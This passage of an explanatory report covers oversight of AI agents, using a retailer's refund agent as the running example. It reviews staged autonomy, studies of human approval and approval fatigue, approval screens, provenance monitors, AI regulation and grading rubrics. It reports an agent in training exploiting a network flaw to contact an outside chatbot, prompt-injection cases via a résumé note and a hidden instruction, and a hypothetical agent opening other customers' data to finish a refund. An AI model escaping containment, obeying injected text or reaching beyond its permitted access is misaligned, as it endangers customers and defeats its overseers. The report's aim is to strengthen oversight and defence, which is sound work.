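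After an incident, the reviewers should find out which row was wrong. They may have missed a harm or trusted a control that didn't work. Regular reviews, here every six months, are meant to catch slow changes that no single event reveals.

Telemetry can also reopen a review between those dates:

| Signal | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A model name that isn't in the review | The supplier has updated the model | Return to the old version if possible; rerun all tests |
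| A new fingerprint for the instructions or policy | Someone has edited them | Restore the approved text until the new one passes |
| An unlisted tool or tool version | New access, or a change in what the data mean | Block the tool; review its effects |
| A payment without an "allow" decision, or a stranger's order in a run | A control has failed | Withdraw `issue_refund`; repeat the whole review |
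| Claims from a new country, or 25% more cases than expected | The agent is working outside the tested conditions | Test the new cases; update the review |
| Approvers miss more of the errors planted to test them | Human approval is weaker than the reviewers assumed | Lower the limits or improve the approval screen |

Software can make most of these comparisons at the start of each run. It can also enforce the expiry date by having the payment service refuse the agent's credentials from that day on. The owner therefore needs a warning a month ahead, to leave time for the next review.

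OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives an example of review before each wider use of a model. OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so safety depends less on isolation and more on how the model itself behaves.

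An incident also led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and add barriers at two independent layers. On September 20, an agent in training had used a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's August rules had given staff 30 minutes to clear the most serious alarms.

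### Four stages of autonomy

A company can give an agent more freedom in stages, as it collects evidence:

| Stage | What happens to a refund | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | The agent drafts a decision; an employee decides and pays | Same decision and amount as employees in 98% of 1,000 cases they decided without seeing the draft |
| Action after approval | The agent prepares the payment; the payment service waits for an employee | No harmful error in 6,000 carefully checked cases; approvers catch most planted errors |
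| Action within limits | The agent pays up to $200 to the original card; other refunds wait | Six months without a failed control; error rate below the level in the review |
| Action with later audit | The agent pays without waiting; employees check a sample afterwards | |

The percentages and periods are only suggestions, but the figure of 6,000 cases is based on the retailer's agent, which makes a seriously harmful mistake in about one run in 2,000. An agent with that error rate would have about a 5% chance ($0.9995^{6000}$) of completing 6,000 independent cases without such a mistake. Checking the cases at five minutes each takes 500 hours, but this only has to be done before the move.

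Even if employees approve 99% of the agent's proposals in the approval stage, this doesn't prove that the agent is very good, because the employees may have stopped reading the proposals. The retailer should therefore keep having employees decide a few randomly chosen cases without seeing the agent's answer.

The stage should depend on the action as well as the agent. Anthropic lets users of its products set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The retailer's agent could look up orders freely, pay small refunds within limits, ask for approval before exchanging goods and only suggest replies to legal complaints. Companies can also limit how long an agent works alone. Many deployed agents run for ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

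Moving an agent back should require much less evidence than moving it up. A single disclosure of a stranger's address is reason enough to move it back, and so is a new model that hasn't passed the tests. Anyone on call may move the agent back, just as they may stop it, but moving it up requires a review. It often makes sense to move back only the affected type of claim, because the retailer doesn't have the staff to approve 200,000 refunds a month.

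Not every action needs to reach the final stage. An audit comes too late for actions the retailer can't easily undo, so the retailer may reasonably keep large refunds at the approval stage permanently.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest study of human involvement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents from thousands of customers made through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic could not link these calls into whole runs. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it could follow complete sessions.

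About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude make these classifications from each call's context, and for privacy reasons staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand. In checks against internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

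These averages are of little use for judging a refund agent. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and agents that make many calls per task counted for more in the sample. Editing a file is easy to undo, but the refund agent moves money in one of its three tool calls and then writes to the customer. That message resembles Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest calls in the sample may also have been tests.

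In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

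That interpretation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Claude also sorted the reasons for interruptions. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike an agent seldom reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group differs from the beginners in more than experience.

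On the programming interface, people were involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits if businesses use them with fewer interruptions, but independent experiments give some support to its doubts about approval.

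### How often reviewers catch errors

People often miss errors that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch, just as the payment service's check didn't catch the $90 coat refund. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases (39%).

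Participants were usually confident even when they missed the mistake, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes when people fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and beginners 17%, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. For the retailer, this suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of the order system rather than their experience with AI.

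Seeing the agent fail may help people catch its mistakes for a while. Participants caught a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Results also improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Practice could explain part of this improvement, but telling approvers about the errors they let through takes little effort and is worth trying.

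People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface.

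Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé steered the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. The participants were ordinary users who had not been warned about attacks, so trained approvers would probably do better. Warnings worked best when they interrupted people's work and took little effort to check.

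### Approval fatigue

Approvers may also become less careful as they review more. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest tenth of reviews.

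Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' code rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. This counts somewhat against the natural explanation that the agents had improved, though the study had no direct measure of code quality. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

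Yu and colleagues see the fall in comments as a sign of habit, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because people who approve code usually have less to comment on. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was piling up. The study gives good reason to suspect approval fatigue among these reviewers, but doesn't prove it.

Some users turn on automatic approval instead of reviewing each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits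 whatever the script contains. All the reports describe failures, so they don't measure how often automatic approval goes well.

Even careful reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and reached an agreement of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It is therefore better to ask an approver a factual question, such as "Did the customer pay at least this much for the item?", than to ask "Is this refund risky?"

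### What an approver should see

Better information seems to help approvers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless by themselves. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

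Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four approval screens, decided on 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
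| The same facts, with the consequence summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary's advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it could be due to chance. The summary also didn't help approvers catch violations that depended on several intermediate steps. They let through 7 of 30 with either screen.

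Hossain and colleagues built their summary screen on four principles that also apply easily to refunds. The screen should repeat the original rule word for word, give the exact action from a trusted record, state the combined result, and link each fact to its evidence. Most people would approve a $90 refund if a short prompt showed them only that the damaged coat was listed at $90. A better screen would quote the policy, "Refund the price paid", state that the customer paid $72 and would receive $90, and link to the discount line in the order.

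The payment service must also check the refund again when it pays. If an employee approves a refund in the evening and a colleague refunds the same coat by phone overnight, the approval is out of date by morning. An approval should cover only the exact amount, order and card on the screen, and never override the price check.

### Frequent approval or fewer, better-informed approvals

The argument for frequent approval is strongest when an agent is new. Nobody knows yet which cases are dangerous, so a rule that sends only "risky" cases to a person may pick the wrong ones. People who see every action can notice kinds of error that no rule covers. Even a mediocre approver stops some harmful payments, and approval may be the last chance to prevent harm from an irreversible action. Some laws also require human oversight of certain uses, even if a company doubts its value.

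Against this, approvals take time, and approvers refuse some honest customers. The error rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of the trade-off at the retailer, again assuming 100 seriously harmful refunds a month, 60 of them among the 10,000 above $200:

| Arrangement | Hours of work a month | Harmful refunds stopped | Honest claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, every refund | 906 | 45 | 16,700 |
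| Short prompt, refunds above $200 | 45 | 27 | 830 |
| Full log, refunds above $200 | 107 | 41 | 1,240 |
| Consequence summary, refunds above $200 | 92 | 46 | 1,410 |

Reviewing 5% of refunds with a good screen stops about as many harmful ones as reviewing all of them with a poor one, and takes a tenth of the work. The actual numbers would differ, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with 0.6% of refunds above $200, and people who almost never see a bad case would probably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe. A refusal should lead to a second review rather than be final, since nearly all the refused customers are honest.

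Automatic checks can reduce the number of approvals further. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. When an agent makes a new file $z'$ from files $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits the origins $L$ of all of them:

$$L(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i)$$

A file made from raw invoice rows keeps that label whatever the file is called, so the monitor can check it against the user's rule before the agent sends it. The monitor allows an action, reports a violation, or returns "unknown" if records are missing. In 120 attack runs with a small Llama model, blocking violations and unknowns cut harmful runs from 52 to 6. In 120 harmless runs, completed tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when records were incomplete, the monitor caught 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the agent completed only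 77% of harmless tasks.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to people and stating what evidence is missing. This seems a better use of approvers than asking them to repeat checks that software does well, such as comparing a refund with the price paid.

For long tasks, a person can approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic added such a mode to Claude Code because users sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. Approving a plan would be of little use for a refund that takes 8.4 seconds, but it would suit an agent that has to close 500 old claims. An employee could check the rule for choosing claims and a list of exceptions before the agent starts. Software must then stop the agent if it departs from the plan, because the agent may encounter a hidden instruction after the approval.

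On balance, the evidence favours close approval at launch and for irreversible actions, and fewer, better-informed approvals for other actions once an agent has a track record. No study in a real company has yet compared the two policies directly, so the retailer should measure how well its own approvers judge the agent's actions.

Real cases provide too little data for that. If five employees share the 10,000 large refunds, each sees about 12 harmful ones a month, and nobody knows which ones they missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, and moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. With 20 planted refunds per employee each month, the retailer could tell whether the group catches about 75% or about 50% of them, but not reliably which employee catches the most. Employees will approve some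 of the planted refunds, so the payment service has to recognize them and refuse to pay them.

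## What do laws and official standards require?

So far the retailer has chosen its own records, alarms and approval points, but companies also have legal duties for some agents. The European Union's AI Act sets out detailed duties, and breaching any of most of them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Much of what governments publish about agents is only advice, including NIST AI 800-4 and the six cyber agencies' joint guidance.

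The AI Act covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and some companies elsewhere whose systems' output is used in the EU. It sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds a refund agent on a rented model is both provider and deployer of the agent. An employer that buys a ready-made hiring agent is normally only its deployer.

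A deployer can also become a provider, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. This could happen to an employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the assistant's supplier to share its technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer should check for that condition before it starts, or it might have to prove compliance without the supplier's help.

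### When an agent counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties on logging and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I). The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III. *Annex III*, by the software company INNOQ, summarizes those uses, which include employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

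Refunds are not on the list, so the refund agent is normally not high-risk. It could become high-risk if it gained another function, such as judging whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A telephone version that inferred anger from a customer's voice could count as emotion recognition, which is also on the list.

An agent that helps to choose employees usually is high-risk, but it depends on the task. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples:

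| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants or score their answers | Yes | The result affects who gets an interview |
| Search online profiles and draw up a shortlist | Yes | The system filters candidates |
| Check applicants' backgrounds and rate their risk | Yes | The system profiles people |
| Propose interview times | No | The task is purely logistical |
| Confirm a professional licence in an official register | No | The answer is a fact, and staff follow up any problem |

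A hiring tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the exceptions for minor tasks never apply to a listed system that profiles people. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before launch and register the system.

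A vendor probably couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the ranking of applicants among several agents, each with a small task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines are not binding, but Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects authorities to start from them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

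### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The amendments postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | February 2, 2025; current wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
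| Logs, human oversight and deployers' duties, for Annex III uses such as hiring (Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26) | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |

The first two rules apply to the refund agent now, even though it is not high-risk. AKOS confirms that the postponement does not cover systems that talk directly to people. The retailer should therefore make sure customers know they are writing to an AI system.

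The rules on providers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) are in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company's hiring agent launched today therefore seems to fall outside both articles for now. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

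Article 111 gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigning their products. The exemption may not last long for agents because they change often. The amendments don't settle whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change of design, so a vendor that plans to rely on the exemption needs legal advice on that point.

### Logs and how long to keep them

The European Commission publishes the articles discussed here on its website as *Article 12*, *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*.

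Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

The article lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a person by their face. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to work out its own list, and could reasonably start with the versions, permissions and approvals in the refund agent's audit record.

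Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. The right period depends on the system's purpose. If rejected applicants can bring a claim after a year, for example, an employer has good reason to keep the logs longer than six months. A vendor that hosts the agent probably controls most of the logs, so the employer should secure access to them in the contract.

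### Human oversight and monitoring by the deployer

Article 14, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, reject them and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

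Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of an agent's mistakes than beginners did, which supports the emphasis on competence. But Article 26 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could appoint qualified recruiters, give them a stop button and still not know whether they notice bad rankings. Planting known errors, as the retailer did with refunds, would help the employer find out.

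The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. An employer that uses an AI agent for hiring must also tell applicants that the agent is involved in decisions about them.

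### Monitoring and incident reports by the provider

Before selling a hiring agent, the provider must prepare technical documentation, set up a quality management system and do its own assessment of whether the agent meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale and throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. A vendor whose hiring agent takes information from a separate CV-reading agent would therefore need to watch for errors that pass from one to the other. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by September 2, 2027, three months before the hiring rules start.

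Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, these include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify, while an $18 overpayment falls far short.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did. In most cases, it has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

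Suppose a vendor launches a hiring agent in January 2028, and an update makes it rank applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones. When the employer discovers this on March 6, it should suspend the agent and must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deadline runs from the employer's discovery, the vendor must report by March 21. It may send an incomplete report first.

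The vendor must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the agent and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Before fixing the agent, it should therefore preserve the faulty version, including its instructions, tools and model settings. If it rents the model, it also needs to know how long the supplier will keep that version of the model available.

The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If the same corporate group developed both the hiring agent and its underlying model, the report goes to the Commission's AI Office instead.

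### Why a complete log can describe a wrong decision

A log can meet Article 12 even when the decision it records is wrong. Suppose a hiring agent reads an application at 10:02 and mistakes ten years of experience for one. It scores the application 61 out of 100 and ranks the applicant 80th of 200, and a recruiter confirms the rejection at 10:05. The log correctly records the times, the score, the rank, the recruiter's confirmation and the version of the agent.

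To find the mistake, someone has to compare the score with the application and the job requirements. Discrimination is harder to find, because one applicant's log can look reasonable even if the agent ranks a whole group too low. Finding it requires comparing results across many similar applicants. Article 15 of the Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But even high average accuracy doesn't show that a particular applicant's score was right.

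*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that when people and AI systems work together, ordinary logs don't record enough to satisfy even Article 12. These logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the example, the log records that the recruiter confirmed the rejection, but not whether the recruiter read the application. The paper's reading of Article 12 is debatable, since the article requires a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose and doesn't explicitly require a record of how people worked with it. Recording more of the recruiter's work would still help to find out why an error got through.

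### United States: security overlays and bank guidance

NIST publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. US federal agencies must use it for their systems, but it is voluntary for companies. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems with several agents.

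Neither agent overlay is available yet. As of its October 20 update, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* included only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026, and a general concept paper, from August 2025. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name doesn't limit the overlays to more powerful systems, and older documents still use the old name, COSAiS.

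The retailer can use the general catalogue until the agent overlays appear. It has controls for least privilege (AC-6), event logging (AU-2) and protecting audit records (AU-9), but the retailer would have to work out for itself how these controls apply to an agent that reads hostile text.

US bank regulators have long published guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. They replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

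Suppose a bank's agent handles disputed card payments and calls a statistical model that estimates the chance of fraud. The guidance covers the fraud model but not the agent, and it is not enforceable even for the fraud model. According to KPMG (2026), regulators will criticize a bank only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

Banks still have to manage agents despite the exclusion. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote in the guidance that leaves controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. An article in American Banker criticizes leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. Banks could use the guidance's main topics, such as testing, monitoring and clear roles, but not all of its methods, because it defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, whereas an agent also takes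 actions. In April, the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of agents "in the near future".

### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added best-practice guidance on agents to its AI technical standard for government. The addendum covers agents from design to retirement and has eight new statements, each with one or more criteria.

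Under criteria AGT.8.1 and AGT.8.2, agencies should continuously look for drift, anomalies and new risks, and also track changes in the agent's surroundings, such as its constraints and authorizations. Changes in the surroundings are easy to overlook. If the retailer cut the limit for unapproved refunds from $200 to $100 but the agent's software kept the old limit, the agent's behaviour would not change, but its unapproved refunds above $100 would no longer be authorized.

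Under Statement 41 and Criterion 147, agencies should have kill switches, a way to return to the last known safe state, and secure procedures for retiring an agent. Retiring the refund agent would include cancelling its keys and securing its logs. Restoring an earlier version of the software would not recover money the agent had already paid out, so the retailer would need a separate procedure for that.

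The addendum also calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" to support human review. An auditor should check these logs, like any reasoning a model writes, against the tool calls and the final result.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers any organization that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly.

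Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If the refund agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer could not avoid liability just by showing that it had followed the framework.

### Records and reviews in each instrument

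A contract can make a voluntary standard binding, for example if a business customer requires its suppliers to follow it. The last column gives each instrument's status without such a contract.

| Instrument | Records and reviews | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider of a hiring agent | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; technical documentation; assessment before sale; monitoring plan; serious-incident reports | Binding; main duties start December 2, 2027 |
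| EU AI Act, deployer of a hiring agent | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months; human oversight; monitoring in use; notices to workers and applicants; incident notices | Binding from December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, ordinary refund agent | No high-risk logs or reviews; customers must know they are dealing with AI | Binding since August 2, 2026 |
| NIST overlays for agents | None published as of October 20, 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
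| US bank guidance on model risk | None for agents, which it excludes | Not enforceable |
| Australia's agentic addendum | Reasoning logs; evaluation; continuous monitoring; shutdown and recovery arrangements | Best-practice guidance for government agencies; voluntary for companies |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Risk assessment before launch; clear human accountability; technical controls | Voluntary |

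## How can a single piece of agent work be judged?

To decide whether a particular refund was right, somebody has to grade the run. That requires choosing what to look at, what counts as a failure, and who or what does the grading. None of these laws and standards covers how to do this.

### Final state, text and steps

A grader can look at the final state (what the run changed in other systems), the text the customer received, or the steps the agent took. The grade can depend on which of these the grader checks. In each case below, the customer is owed $72 for the torn coat.

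| What happened | Final state | Message | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $90 and tells the customer so | Wrong | Accurate about the payment | Right tools in the right order, wrong amount |
| The agent pays $72 but writes that $90 is on its way | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The payment fails, and the agent writes that the money is on its way | Wrong | Wrong | Ignored an error |
| The agent pays $72 without reading the policy | Right | Right | Skipped a check |
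| The agent pays $72 after opening a file of other customers' orders | Right | Right | Forbidden access |

In the last case, suppose the order database is slow to respond, so the agent looks for the price elsewhere. It finds the price in a spreadsheet of the day's sales that an employee left in a shared folder. The spreadsheet also contains the names and addresses of thousands of customers. The refund is correct, and a verifier that compares the systems before and after the run will pass the run, because reading a file changes nothing. Only the trace or the folder's access log would show that the agent opened the customer data.

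The agent may just have been lucky in the run where it skipped the policy. It assumed the retailer refunds the price paid, which is true for damaged goods, but the retailer might refund only the delivery charge for a late parcel. Grading the steps can expose a habit of skipping the policy before it causes a wrong payment.

Step grading can also penalize good work. An agent may read the policy before or after the order, and either is fine, but a grader that compares every run with a single approved sequence will fail one of them. It is usually better to list the few steps that must happen, such as reading the current policy before paying, and the few that must never happen, such as opening a stranger's order. The agent can do the rest in any sequence.

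### Programs, people and model judges

| | Program check | Person | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for | Amounts, recipients, forbidden tools | Photos, disputed claims, unclear policy | Whether a message answers the customer, at high volume |
| Typical mistake | Fails a correct run that the rule didn't foresee | Gets tired, misreads, differs from colleagues | Believes a convincing message |
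| Grading 200,000 runs | A few minutes of computing | 16,700 hours at five minutes each | 220 hours at four seconds each, many of them in parallel |

A single run can need three kinds of grader, so the retailer should choose one for each question about the run. A program can compare the refund with the price paid, a model judge can check whether the message answers the customer, and a person can look at the photo of the seam.

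Program checks need testing too. Suppose the customer paid for the $72 coat with $50 from a gift card and $22 from a bank card. A check that compares the refund with the bank card charge would mark a correct $72 refund as wrong.

Having people grade everything would take more than 100 full-time employees, and they would still make mistakes, as the experiments on human approval showed. A model judge is cheap enough to use on every run, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task. The judge in *StepShield* caught nearly all rogue runs, but the judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* missed most false successes.

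The judge also needs evidence from outside the conversation. From the conversation alone, "We have refunded the price you paid, $90" looks like good service. With the order, the policy and the ledger entry, the judge can compare the agent's message with what happened.

### A rubric for the refund agent

A rubric works best when its criteria are observable, meaning that a grader can point to the evidence for each answer. A grader can answer "Does the message state the amount and when it will arrive?" by checking the text, while the answer to "Was the agent helpful?" depends a lot on personal taste.

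This rubric would fit on one page. The first three questions have no points, because a "yes" to any of them fails the whole run.

| Question | Grader | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent refund more than the customer paid for the items, less earlier refunds? | Program | Fails the run |
| Did money go anywhere except the original means of payment? | Program | Fails the run |
| Did the agent open or disclose another customer's data? | Program; a person for disclosures | Fails the run |
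| Does the decision to pay, refuse or pass on the case follow the policy for this type of claim? | Person or model judge | 4 |
| Is the amount exactly what the policy prescribes? | Program | 3 |
| Did the agent read the current policy before deciding? | Program | 1 |
| Does the message state the amount and date, and do both match the ledger? | Model judge with the ledger entry | 1 |
| Does the message answer every question the customer asked? | Model judge | 1 |

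Each answer is "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If no overriding failure occurred, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of scored questions that the grader could answer, $w_i$ is the number of points for question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If an overriding failure occurred, $S$ is 0.

Both the $90 refund and the run that opened the spreadsheet should fail. Without the overriding failures, the refund would score 7 out of 10, since only the amount was wrong, and the other run would score 10.

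The "cannot tell" option is for cases such as a photo too blurred to show whether the seam tore or somebody cut it. A grader without that option has to guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guess from a finding. But because unanswered questions don't count toward the score, a run with very little evidence can score 100%. The retailer should report the share of "cannot tell" answers next to the scores. It should also send a run to a person if the grader cannot answer one of the first four questions. If the person can't answer it either, the record is missing something, and the retailer may need to ask customers for a second photo.

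The points are fairly arbitrary. A manager will learn more from the percentage of runs that pass each question than from an average score.

### What companies did in 2025

Published evidence on how companies grade their agents is thin. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 responses to an online survey. Its main results are based on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one on evaluation. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules, while 39% combined model judges with human checks.

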